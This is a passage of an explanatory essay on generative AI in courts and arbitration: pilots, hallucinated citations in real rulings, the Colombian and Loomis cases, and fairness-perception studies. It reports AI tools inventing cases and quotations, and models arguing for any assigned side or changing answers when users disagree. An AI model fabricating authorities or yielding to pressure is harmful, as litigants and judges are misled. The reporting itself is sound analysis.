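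Other surveys give higher figures, mainly because their participants were different. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a National Center for State Courts study in which every participating judge used generative AI, but they had already been identified as early adopters. Frequent use was also common among the Pakistani judges, but they were volunteers.

### What official programmes leave to the judge

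Courts have begun to offer their own AI tools, mostly for preparation rather than decisions. Scottish Legal News reported in June 2026 (*England*) that the UK's Ministry of Justice planned to test AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales. The assistants are meant to summarize documents, research precedents, manage case files and identify cases ready for trial. The ministry promised "highly controlled" tests before any wider use and said AI would have no role in judicial decisions.

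Finding cases that are ready for trial may be harder to separate from judicial decisions than it sounds. If a judge relies on the assistant's list, a defendant whose file the software misreads could wait longer in custody. The judge would still set trial dates, but might never look at the files the software left out.

India is piloting two AI tools in its courts, according to IANS's *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026). One helps judges with legal research, and the other transcribes and translates dictated orders and judgments. Judges who dictate still compose the judgment themselves, but a transcription error could change an order, for example by turning "fifteen" days into "fifty". The government has set aside 535.7 million rupees for emerging technologies in the courts, including AI, and the Supreme Court and the High Courts set the policies for using AI.

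Chinese courts go further and use some software that drafts judgments. Ferrari and colleagues also mention a national AI model for the judiciary, meant to serve judges, lawyers and the public.

The Superior Court of Québec ran one of the few pilots with published results. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), covers 22 judges who used nine AI agents between December 2025 and March 2026. The agents had narrow tasks, such as finding articles of the Civil Code and translating or improving a text. They were not connected to one another, so they were closer to specialized chatbots than to the agents in simulated trials. The court excluded the final drafting of judgments from the pilot. It also told judges not to enter confidential information from ongoing cases, because it could not guarantee that the data would stay in Canada.

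Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 17 had used the agents to revise text and 10 to do legal research. Twelve recommended wider use. The quality of specialized legal research varied. The court had planned a control group but dropped it because supporting the participants took too much work, so the results mostly reflect volunteers' opinions of the tools.

### An arbitrator that drafts the award

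The American Arbitration Association runs the programme in which AI comes closest to deciding cases. Arbitration is a private alternative to court. In November 2025, the association opened its AI arbitrator to two-party construction disputes that need no oral hearing (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both parties must agree to use it.

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator consists of several agents, according to Mayer Brown's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases* (2025). The association trained it on earlier construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator*. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out four steps.

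1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The AI summarizes the submissions, and the parties check whether the summaries are accurate.
3. The AI analyses the claims and the evidence, applies the law and drafts a proposed award with references to the file.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary, and issues the award.

The second step is a useful safeguard that JudgeGPT and most simulated trials lack. In the invoice claim, either party could correct a wrong note about the approved proofs before it affected the reasoning. But the parties comment before the AI applies the law, so only the human arbitrator can catch a legal error in the draft. The arbitrator also sees a proposed outcome before deciding, and may anchor on it.

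The association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, describes a somewhat different sequence, in which the parties can also edit the AI's analysis of the issues before the human arbitrator evaluates the outcome. They could then object if the AI had missed or misunderstood a legal point.

The same page advertises cost savings of 35% to 45% and decisions 20% to 25% sooner. Little experience supported such figures at first, when only one case was on the docket, and Akin's *International Arbitration* describes the time saving as a projection. The association says the human arbitrator is responsible for the decision and the signed award.

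### Two federal orders that skipped review

On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case. It also misquoted the law, made factual statements that the record did not support and referred to four people who do not appear in the case. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors in a motion.

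Wingate then replaced the order with a corrected but backdated version and removed the original from the case's public docket. He called the mistakes "clerical" and declined to explain them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

Three days after Wingate's order, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a decision in a securities case against a biopharmaceutical company. The defendants' lawyers had found that it attributed made-up quotations to the defendants and to the cited rulings. It also stated that courts in earlier cases had refused to dismiss claims that they had actually dismissed. This kind of error is more dangerous than an invented case because a clerk who only looks up the citation will find that the case exists.

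In October 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask both judges whether anyone in their chambers had used AI. FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* quotes their replies. In Wingate's chambers, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public information on the docket. In Neals's chambers, an intern had used ChatGPT without permission and without telling anyone. Neals had already prohibited such use, but only verbally.

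Both judges said the draft had reached the docket before the usual review, which in Wingate's chambers involves several rounds and software that checks citations. If that is right, the two cases show that a draft can become a public order without normal review, but not whether such review catches AI errors. The weak point was the filing step, which a rule about AI would not have fixed.

The judges chose different remedies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with all cited cases printed and attached. The printed cases make it easy to spot an invented ruling or a false quotation from a real one, but the reviewer has to read the case file to catch mentions of people who never appeared in the case. Neals put the ban on AI in writing and added several levels of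 review. The review is probably more valuable, since the intern had already ignored one ban.

Grassley also asked both judges to put the original orders back on the docket. If a court replaces an order without saying so, a party that wants to appeal, or to complain about how the judge worked, loses its best evidence, which is the text the court first issued.

### Invented cases in Quebec

In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a judgment of the Quebec Superior Court cited case law that did not exist. The judgment, in a commercial fraud case, was for more than $120 million. The defendants appealed, alleging that it included invented decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada. National's *Where's the source for this?* notes that nobody has confirmed that AI was used. False references can also come from a mistyped citation or a party's brief that the judge copied. For the appeal,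 the cause may matter less than whether the judgment still has adequate reasons without the false references.

The report made rules for AI seem more urgent to the judges, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). In September, the province's courts adopted joint guidelines that bar judges from blaming an error on the AI tool.

In a second Quebec dispute, an arbitrator dismissed a claim against the public health authority in August 2025. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the arbitrator's analysis cited five sources that did not exist (three court cases, an arbitral award and an academic article) and a real tribunal decision that did not support the point. The Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026 and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's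 *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026).

Ziegler and Cyr (2026) explain in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* that the court annulled the award because the invented authorities were central to it and the arbitrator had in effect delegated the writing of the reasons to a third party. If a judge lets a model write the reasons and hardly checks them, a party could raise the same objection about delegation even when every citation is real. But in this case the award's errors proved the lack of checking, and without such errors the delegation would be much harder to prove.

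### An order written by the winning side

In American courts, judges often ask one party's lawyer to draft an order, which the judge then signs. A hallucination in the lawyer's draft can therefore end up in a ruling even if nobody in the court uses AI.

This seems to have happened in a Georgia divorce case. The husband filed for divorce in April 2022 and served the papers by publication, a method for people whose address is unknown. The court granted the divorce in July. In October 2023 his wife, who said she had moved to Texas, asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases.

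Judge Watkins's opinion for the Court of Appeals of Georgia in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) concerned a trial court order that cited two fictitious cases. The husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order, and had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. When the wife pointed out on appeal that the cases were fictitious, the lawyer did not respond to this and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were either invented or irrelevant. The brief cited one of the invented cases to support a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees for the appeal.

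The wife had not supplied a transcript of the trial court's hearing. Georgia appeal judges normally presume in that situation that the trial court followed the law, but the Court of Appeals held that the two fictitious cases in the order rebutted the presumption. It could not meaningfully review the order with those cases in it, so it set the order aside and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum under its rules, but made no finding on who or what had inserted the cases.

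The invented cases distracted from a more basic question, whether the wife had proper notice of the divorce. She said she never did, and if she was right, the judgment might be invalid. Almost three years after the divorce, no court had yet given her a reliable answer.

*Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) describes two more Georgia decisions, from May and June 2026. In the first, the state's Supreme Court punished a lawyer who had drafted an order with invented cases, and sent the matter back for a new order without them. In the second, the Court of Appeals criticised an order drafted by the plaintiffs' lawyer that ignored binding precedent, misquoted cases and relied on at least one that did not exist. The appeals court called the trial court's failure to notice any of this "regrettable". One Georgia trial judge's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial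 Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Fulton County Superior Court, 2026) now covers the certification of citations, including those in proposed orders.

### Who corrected the rulings and who paid

| Ruling | What became of it | How the affected party got there | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingate's order | Replaced by a corrected version | Motion to the same judge | The judge, in a letter to the Senate |
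| Neals's decision | Withdrawn | Lawyers reported the errors | The judge, in a letter to the Senate |
| Quebec fraud judgment | Appeal filed | Appeal | Nobody yet, as AI use is unconfirmed |
| Quebec arbitral award | Annulled | Application to a court | The arbitrator lost the case to a successor |
| Georgia divorce order | Set aside, new hearing | Appeal with the court's permission | The husband's lawyer, fined $2,500 |

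Each of these rulings stayed in force until a judge acted, which in the known cases happened because a party had complained. The wife in Georgia argued that the order was "void on its face", but the Court of Appeals set it aside and sent the case back. A seriously defective ruling can bind parties who do not challenge it, as in the Espinosa case.

The remedies also differed in how much they helped the parties. Withdrawal was quick and reopened the question that Neals had decided. Wingate's correction fixed the text but left the state law blocked, so the state gained little except accurate reasons. The parties to the Quebec arbitration waited more than eight months for the annulment and then had to start again with a new arbitrator.

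The only person in the table who paid a penalty was a lawyer. Judges in the United States are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings, so a party who loses money because of a faulty order normally cannot recover it from the judge. A Senate committee can ask questions and publish the answers, but it cannot change a ruling or discipline a judge. Unlike the parties' motions, however, Grassley's inquiry did establish which tools the two chambers had used.

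The companies that make the tools did not accept responsibility for the errors either. A Perplexity spokesperson told FedScoop that the company never claims complete accuracy and advises users to check its answers. In practice, this leaves responsibility with the judge who signs the ruling. In a ruling that Mawson quotes, the South African judge Ingrid Opperman likewise wrote that responsibility for accuracy "in all respects rests with the author".

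It is easier to hold judges responsible for their use of AI when they disclose it. The South African judge who had ChatGPT reconcile a borrower's car payments said so in the judgment, and added that the result had been checked and was accurate. The borrower lost the car, but a lawyer handling an appeal would know which calculation to check first. Wingate and Neals explained the role of AI only after a senator asked.

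### Why the known cases give no error rate

It is tempting to count the faulty rulings and conclude that AI errors in judgments are rare, or that they are spreading. The count supports neither conclusion, because it depends on three unknown numbers:

known faulty rulings = N × p × d

The number of AI-assisted rulings publicly known to be faulty depends on how many such rulings judges issue, how often they contain a serious error, and how many of those errors are detected and made public. Suppose judges issue 10,000 such rulings and five faulty ones become known. The error rate could be 0.1% with half of the errors made public (10,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 5), or 5% with one in a hundred made public (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5). The same five known cases could therefore come from a total of 10 faulty rulings or 500.

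The survey does not give N, because it counts judges rather than rulings and because a judge may not know that a clerk used AI. Nobody has measured d either, but it is probably higher for some parties than for others. The errors in the two federal orders were exposed by a state attorney general and by the lawyers in a securities case, who had the skill and money to check every quotation. In the Los Angeles debt cases, there is usually no opponent to notice an invented precedent.

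Detection also depends on the type of error. Invented cases are easy to expose, but it takes much more work to show that a judgment overlooked a document or gave too little weight to a defence. A reader might also blame the judge rather than the AI for such a fault. One judge in the American survey had heard of a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. A program that checks citations would not have caught this error. The known cases therefore overrepresent invented citations and misquotations and are a poor guide to which errors are most common.

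The larger counts in the press have the same problem, and they also measure something other than faulty rulings. *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Vernier, 2026) reported in November that 284 Canadian judgments had noted faulty uses of AI, 37 of them in Quebec. In most of these, a judge was criticising what a party had filed, so the court had caught the mistake. As National points out about an earlier count of 249, the data omit fictitious citations that the judge, the opposing lawyers and the parties all miss. A rising count may reflect more errors, more checking, or judges becoming more willing to write about the problem.

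Errors that chambers catch in time are missing too. Another judge in the survey described a law clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write a memo she had already written herself. Ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. She never intended to use the AI's memo, but a clerk with less time might have, and a faulty ruling could have followed if the next reader had missed the fake cases.

Auditing a random sample of rulings would give an estimate of the error rate, as the audit of default judgments in Los Angeles did. A similar audit of AI use would need a record of which rulings were written with AI, and a comparison group written without it. Otherwise, a court could blame AI for errors its judges were already making.

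## Whether parties still get a fair hearing

A judgment can be free of errors and still be unfair to the losing party. In the invoice claim, the restaurant may owe exactly the sum a model proposed, even if no judge looked at its photographs of the menus. Legal scholars have raised objections about the reasons for a decision, the parties' chance to respond, the court's independence and the need for a human judge. Each objection has a serious reply, usually that human judges have the same fault.

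### Reasons that may not be the real ones

Suppose a model recommends that the restaurant pay €4,000 and explains that the owner's approval of the proofs excuses the misprints. Even if that explanation is legally sound, the model may have produced the figure because the file resembled past cases that printers won, then added the explanation to fit. The restaurant would then be appealing against an argument that played no part in the decision. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo et al., 2025) examines the wider problem of what models' evaluations are based on and how their strategies differ from people's.

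Defenders of AI reply that judges also decide first and find reasons later, and that other people often write the reasons for them. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) discusses the staff attorneys who draft opinions for American judges. The comparison works less well outside the United States. According to the magazine Village, one UK Supreme Court judge told researchers that nobody else would write any part of the judge's judgments.

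The reply is convincing if the objection is that reasons must truthfully record what caused the decision, because appeal courts cannot check that for a human judge either. They ask whether the stated reasons support the order, and they can apply the same test to a model's reasons.

But writing reasons can also change the decision. A judge who favours the printer may discover while writing that the argument about the proofs does not work, and reduce the sum. This safeguard depends on a bad argument being hard to write. The models that Han and colleagues tested argued for whichever side the researchers assigned, so a judge who asks a model to justify €4,000 will probably get several fluent pages, with no warning if the argument is weak. A clerk or a model might object to the result, but models sometimes change their answers when a user disagrees.

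### A judge who consulted ChatGPT last

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, Colombia's Constitutional Court had to decide whether a judge or a machine had given a ruling. A mother whose family lived in extreme poverty had asked a health insurer to waive the fees for her autistic son's treatment and to pay for his transport. A court ruled in the boy's favour in December 2022, and an appeal judge upheld that ruling in January 2023 in a judgment that included answers from ChatGPT 3.5.

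The Corte Constitucional found no breach of due process. The appeal judge had stated a conclusion, then set out the constitutional rules and a precedent with similar facts, and found that the fees were a barrier to the boy's care. The judge announced the questions to ChatGPT and reproduced the answers only after this. Since the judge had already decided and given reasons, the court concluded that ChatGPT had not taken over the judicial function. The court criticised the judge for not fully meeting its standards of transparency and responsibility, but noted that the judge had not given ChatGPT any personal data. It left most of the ruling in place and extended the order on transport, for reasons unrelated to AI.

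In effect, the court removed the machine's text and asked whether a complete decision remained. An appeal court could apply this test to the invoice claim without knowing how a model works. Its weakness is that the court has to infer the order of events from the order of the paragraphs. A judge could ask ChatGPT for the answer, write it up as their own conclusion and mention the tool at the end. The test would then favour that judge over one who admitted consulting ChatGPT first. A dated note of the judge's provisional view, written before opening the tool, would be better evidence.

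Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, connects the ruling with the right to one's "natural judge", the judge the law designates for the case. Losano also asks who is responsible for an error in such a judgment, the judge who signed it or the maker of the program. The ruling treats the judge as responsible throughout.

### Material the parties cannot answer

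Parties have a right to comment on everything that might influence the court, which seems to require that they see a model's draft. The counterargument is that deliberations are confidential, so parties do not see a clerk's memo or the judge's own drafts either.

This reply is sound if the model uses only what is already in the file. But suppose the draft states that customers in the printing trade normally accept a few faulty copies. Neither party mentioned such a custom, and the model may have learned it in training or made it up. If the judge relies on it, the restaurant loses on a point it never had a chance to dispute. The judge should either disclose the point and invite comments or remove it. Retrieval makes this easier because the software can list the documents it added, whereas a claim from the model's training may be impossible to trace.

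Omissions are harder to deal with. If a model's summary leaves out photographs that are in evidence, it adds nothing new for the parties to comment on, but the judge may decide without knowing that the photographs exist. When the summary is confidential, the parties can't see it to point out the omission. The American Arbitration Association's procedure avoids this by letting the parties check the summaries before its AI drafts an award.

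The objection also has a philosophical form. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) discusses the legal theorist Lon Fuller, who held that adjudication is distinctive because it gives the affected party a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments. If a machine cannot respond to reasons, a hearing before it is not really a hearing. The experiments on persuadability partly answer this, since models do change their decisions in response to arguments. They also change them in response to bad arguments and the order of the parties, which is a different fault from being unable to respond to arguments. Whether a system must understand an argument to respond to it properly remains disputed.

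### A risk score with a secret formula

Well before language models, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on an algorithm's role in sentencing in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The algorithm was COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that compares an offender with a group of people who have similar histories.

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk on all three scales, along with a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The judge still cited the risk assessment, as well as the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. The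 two sentences together required six years in prison.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not show the scores were wrong without knowing how the program had calculated them. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court found that a death sentence violated due process because it rested partly on information that the defendant had no opportunity to "deny or explain".

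The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, who had received the same COMPAS report as the judge. He could check its 21 questions and answers about his record, such as the number of earlier arrests, and could argue that other information made the scores misleading. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not as the deciding factor in whether an offender could live safely in the community. It also required future reports to include warnings that the formula was secret, that nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, that some studies had raised concerns about racial disparities, and that such tools needed constant monitoring. *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (Wisconsin State Public Defender, 2016) reports that the vote was 7–0 and that the tool's developer had said he did not design it for sentencing.

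The court was right that Loomis could respond to part of the assessment, but he could check only the inputs, not the formula. If the report correctly listed 12 arrests but the formula gave an arrest that led nowhere the same weight as one that ended in a conviction, Loomis would have good grounds to object but no way to discover them. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know which state's population the program had compared Loomis with. Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the ruling failed to protect due process.

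The rule that a score must not be determinative is also hard to enforce. The sentencing judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and an appeal court can hardly disprove that. The judges in the war crimes experiment did not mention the factor that had influenced them most, so a judge's sincere account may still be wrong. However, *Man and machine* finds that decision aids have had little or no effect on judges' decisions, which makes the sentencing judge's statement more plausible.

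*Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* compares the Wisconsin case with *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), in which Canada's Supreme Court asked for more evidence that risk tools worked. The prison service had used tools developed mainly on non-Indigenous people to make decisions about an Indigenous prisoner. The court held that the service had breached its statutory duty to use accurate information because it had not taken reasonable steps to check that the tools worked for Indigenous offenders, though it did not ban the tools. This puts the burden of proof on the institution that uses the tool, which is fairer than expecting a prisoner to find faults in a formula they cannot see.

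Disclosure would help less with a language model. Even if its developer published everything, a defendant could not work out from billions of numbers how much weight the model gave an arrest. But if the parties had access to the model, they could change one fact in the file and run it again. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who points out that nobody can reliably test a human judge this way, by presenting the same case once with a white defendant and once with a black one.

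### Who controls the tool

A court must be independent of the government and of the parties, and the supplier of its software may be connected to either. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reports that judges in England and Wales have access to Microsoft Copilot and that the Ministry of Justice has an AI unit. The ministry is also responsible for prisons, and prisoners sometimes take it to court. The foundation warns that the use of AI is outpacing independent evidence about its effects on the people the justice system serves.

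There is no evidence that the ministry or Microsoft has used the software to influence a ruling. But whoever configures a drafting tool can choose its hidden instructions, the sources it searches and when a new model replaces the old one. A seemingly harmless instruction to keep reasons short could cause drafts to omit weaker-looking defences in thousands of cases. The judges might not notice, because each would see only a few of the drafts.

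Courts have always depended on governments for money and buildings, and on companies for legal databases, so it is reasonable for them to rely on outside suppliers for AI transcription and most AI research tools. But a tool that proposes an outcome is more like a court-appointed expert, and in the *Test-Achats* case the European Court of Human Rights found a breach because of an expert's links to one party. A court that used a company's model to decide a dispute involving that company would invite the same complaint.

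Courts can reduce the problem by controlling the tool themselves. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* recommends secure infrastructure and contracts with audit rights, and reports that the Dutch judiciary keeps the data from its AI experiments on its own systems. But audits depend on definitions that differ between legal systems. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) compare Chinese courts with those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and conclude that shared terms such as "transparency", "bias" and "fairness" are interpreted in fundamentally different ways. A model that passes a fairness audit in one country may therefore not count as fair in another.

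### Whether the judge has to be human

In *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, Kerr and Mathen (2014) imagine that the head of the US Supreme Court turns out to have been a robot all along, and ask whether it would matter that an artificial intelligence had made many landmark decisions. Anyone who thinks it would matter, even if the opinions were excellent, must value something besides the quality of the text.

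One candidate is accountability. A judge can be questioned, disciplined or removed, as happened to the Virginia judge who tossed a coin, while a model has no career to lose. But human accountability is often weak in practice, as the aftermath of the faulty rulings showed. A government could make a named official answer for every machine-made order, but this would achieve little unless the official had the time and power to refuse orders. An official with both would be doing much of a judge's work.

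Another concern is whether AI can show mercy. Posner and Saran could not get GPT-4o to give weight to sympathy, but favouring a likeable defendant is not the same as showing mercy. A machine could apply the grounds for leniency that the law already lists, such as a confession. It is less clear whether it would recognise a good reason that the law does not list, or should have the authority to act on one. UNSW's *Judging AI use in our courts and tribunals* gives the example of Australian judges who abandoned an old precedent to bring the law into line with a better understanding of Indigenous societies before colonisation. An AI that followed the law as it stood could have decided the other way. However, human departures from the law can also be unjust, and they depend on which judge hears the case. A model could suggest a departure, but few people would want a software supplier to decide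 when the law should change.

The third argument is about recognition. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also discuss, holds that legal procedure respects people by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them. A feature in The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges only compute, and cannot reproduce the feeling that someone has listened to your argument. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, whose work Ebrahimi Afrouzi cites, defend a related idea called role-reversibility, which means that whoever judges should also be someone who could be judged. Unlike a model, a human judge can imagine being in the defendant's position and could one day be there.

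The legal scholar Aziz Huq disputes that any of this amounts to a right. Hietsch's *The Ethical Case for Algorithmic Adjudication* summarises Huq's view that people in court are not automatically entitled to a human judge. Huq also describes the effects of human judicial discretion as "dismaying and socially destructive". Recognition probably matters more to a parent who may lose custody of a child than to a driver who disputes a parking fine. Better accuracy cannot answer the argument from recognition, but a court could largely meet it by guaranteeing a human hearing to anyone who wants one. The argument is therefore much stronger against compulsory machine judging than against an automated first decision.

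### The case for machine judges

Supporters of machine judging point out that many people now get no hearing, or wait years for one. Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, notes that the Crown Court in England and Wales ended 2022 with more than 60,000 outstanding cases. He writes that AI could reduce such backlogs at lower cost and make justice more accessible to people who cannot afford a lawyer. Supporters also expect AI to apply precedents more consistently. But the Crown Court tries serious crimes, where the arguments for a human judge are strongest. The arguments for automation are better in small civil claims, which have simpler facts and lower stakes.

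The boldest claims come from people who sell the technology. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) say that their private arbitration system, Arbitrus, performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They predict that private machine arbitration will gradually outcompete public courts. Even $10,000 is more than twice what the printer is claiming. Arbitration also relies on consent, which a party may give by accepting a retailer's standard terms.

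Volokh argues that we should in principle accept a program as a judge if it regularly won opinion-writing contests against human judges and was secure against hacking. Under this test, it would not matter whether the program thinks or that its opinions did not come from human judgment. It would need to be at least as fair as a human judge, but not perfectly fair.

Axios' *Can judging be automated?* reports that experts disagree about whether a machine that perfectly imitated human judges would be good enough, because it reaches its decisions so differently from them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects to decisions based on correlations, and this objection would apply even to a program that won every contest.

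A more practical problem is that a writing contest rewards persuasive writing. If the jury does not see the case file, as in the Pakistani comparison of judgments, an opinion that left out the misprinted menus might win. The contest also starts after the hearing, so it cannot test whether the machine would have asked the owner about the telephone call. Writing a persuasive opinion seemed a distant goal for software in 2019, but fluent writing is now among the easier parts of a judge's work for a model, so winning would prove less than it would have then.

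Kieffaber (2025) compares judging to chess, where the best human player could now lose ten thousand games in a row to the strongest program. But chess has rules that settle who won, while people disagree about what makes one legal decision better than another.

Comparison with existing courts is still the best argument for automation. In Los Angeles, for example, hurried court staff missed many errors in requests for default judgments. A machine that examined every file properly could give defendants more protection than they get now, even if it fell well short of a careful judge. This supports using AI to check claims that nobody else examines closely, but not to replace a hearing that already works.

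### A judge in control of a machine's draft

In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues describe a "simulated judgments" model that falls between these positions. Despite the name, it concerns real cases. A language model contributes to the text of the judgment, beyond helping with research or clerical work, while the human judge keeps "ultimate epistemic control" and responsibility for the decision. The researchers ask which technical, procedural and other objections genuinely limit this practice, and which ones courts could address through human oversight, institutional design and governance.

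Control should at least mean that the judge knows the evidence well enough to notice what the draft omits, could defend the order without the draft, and has time to reject it. A judge who has read the printer's emails, decided on €3,000 and asked a model to write up the decision clearly meets that standard. A judge who reads only a summary and a proposed order for €4,000 probably does not, even if they change several sentences before signing.

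If judges have this kind of control, good design can answer most of the procedural objections. A judge who decides before seeing the draft can compare its reasons with their own and ask the parties about any new material. Independence needs separate protection, because even a careful judge cannot see how a supplier has configured the tool. The objections about mercy and recognition are much weaker, since a person has heard the case. But this arrangement saves less work than full automation.

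### How fair people think an AI judge is

Public opinion matters to courts, even though it cannot settle these arguments, because people are more likely to obey the law when they consider its procedures fair. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia measured public opinion in two experiments.

In September 2020, they gave 1,710 Americans a short story about John Smith, who loses a case. Depending on the version, he is seeking a $2,500 refund for a camera, bail on a marijuana charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied three other details:

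- whether a human or an algorithm decided
- whether John had a hearing, which in the algorithm's case meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words
- whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that it followed a flowchart that anyone could retrace

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human on average, and the gap did not differ significantly between the three kinds of case. In a second experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points.

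In the second experiment, a hearing raised the ratings by 0.287 points on average and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.295. These sum to 0.582, almost exactly the size of the gap between human and AI judges, so an AI judge that offered both scored about the same as a human judge who offered neither. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this "algorithmic offsetting".

However, both features also raised the ratings of human judges. The published regression results give the following averages, which are rounded.

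| Procedure in the bail story | Human judge | AI judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Not interpretable | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Interpretable | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

When the human and AI judges followed the same procedure, adding a hearing or an interpretable decision did not narrow the gap between them. The gap was slightly wider, but the difference was not statistically significant. An AI judge can therefore offset the gap only by offering more than the human judge does. This could happen in small claims, where a court might afford an automated hearing for everyone but a human hearing for only a few.

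The researchers also estimated why people preferred the human judge. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John could voice his arguments for only 2%. This suggests that people might accept AI judges if they believed their decisions were accurate, which counts against the idea that people value human recognition most. But the estimate relies on a strong, unverifiable statistical assumption. The participants were also reading about a stranger, and might have cared more about a human listener if their own liberty had been at stake.

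The flowchart is another reason for caution, because a language model does not decide by following one. It can give written reasons, and *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested something closer to these on 4,250 people in Germany. The stories described public authorities' decisions about moving a refugee, allocating a daycare place and admitting a student. Some participants saw no reasons, some only a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations, and others an abstract rule or an explanation of the individual case. Individual explanations raised the ratings of both human and automated decisions, but they raised those of automated decisions more, and in some cases effectively closed the gap between the two.

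The researchers wrote the explanations in that experiment, and no machine had made the decisions. People responded to reasons that looked specific to the case, but they could not tell whether those reasons reflected how the decision was made. A court that added fluent reasons to a model's output might improve its ratings in the same way, even if those reasons had nothing to do with the result.

### When a brief review seems fair enough

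Most courts plan to keep a human judge, so the more relevant question is how people see a judge who uses AI. *Fair governance with humans and machines*, an earlier study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, examined policing, school admissions and refugee placement. It found that people rated machine predictions with a high degree of human involvement fairest and fully automated decisions least fair.

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) then tested this for courts in two experiments with 7,651 participants. The cases again involved sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants assessed a decision by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The researchers also varied whether the human review was thorough or brief (Tinbergen Institute, 2025).

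Even minimal human review eliminated the fairness gap overall. It closed the gap fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, whose remaining doubts are hidden in the overall result. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a seriously flawed automated process look legitimate.

This is the clearest evidence that perceived fairness does not prove actual fairness. How thoroughly a judge reviews a draft affects how many errors remain in it, but people's ratings changed little with the thoroughness of the review. In the invoice claim, the restaurant's owner might feel fairly treated after learning that a judge had reviewed the AI's draft. If the judge had spent 30 seconds on it and missed the photographs, the owner would still pay €1,000 too much and might see no reason to appeal.

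A low rating does not prove unfairness either, because people may distrust an AI that examines every document and prefer a judge who has barely read the file. Surveys can show a court whether the public is likely to accept a procedure. Finding out whether the parties had a fair hearing requires checking what they received, what they could answer and whether the judge considered their answers.

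## The rules courts and legislators have set

Court rules almost everywhere reserve the decision itself for a human judge. They differ mainly on drafting. Quebec's courts forbid judges to have AI write their reasons, while Brazil's rules allow it if the judge gives the instructions and finalises the text. Most rules include little about what a judge must check before signing, or what happens to a judgment if the judge ignores the rules.

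### What judges may use AI for

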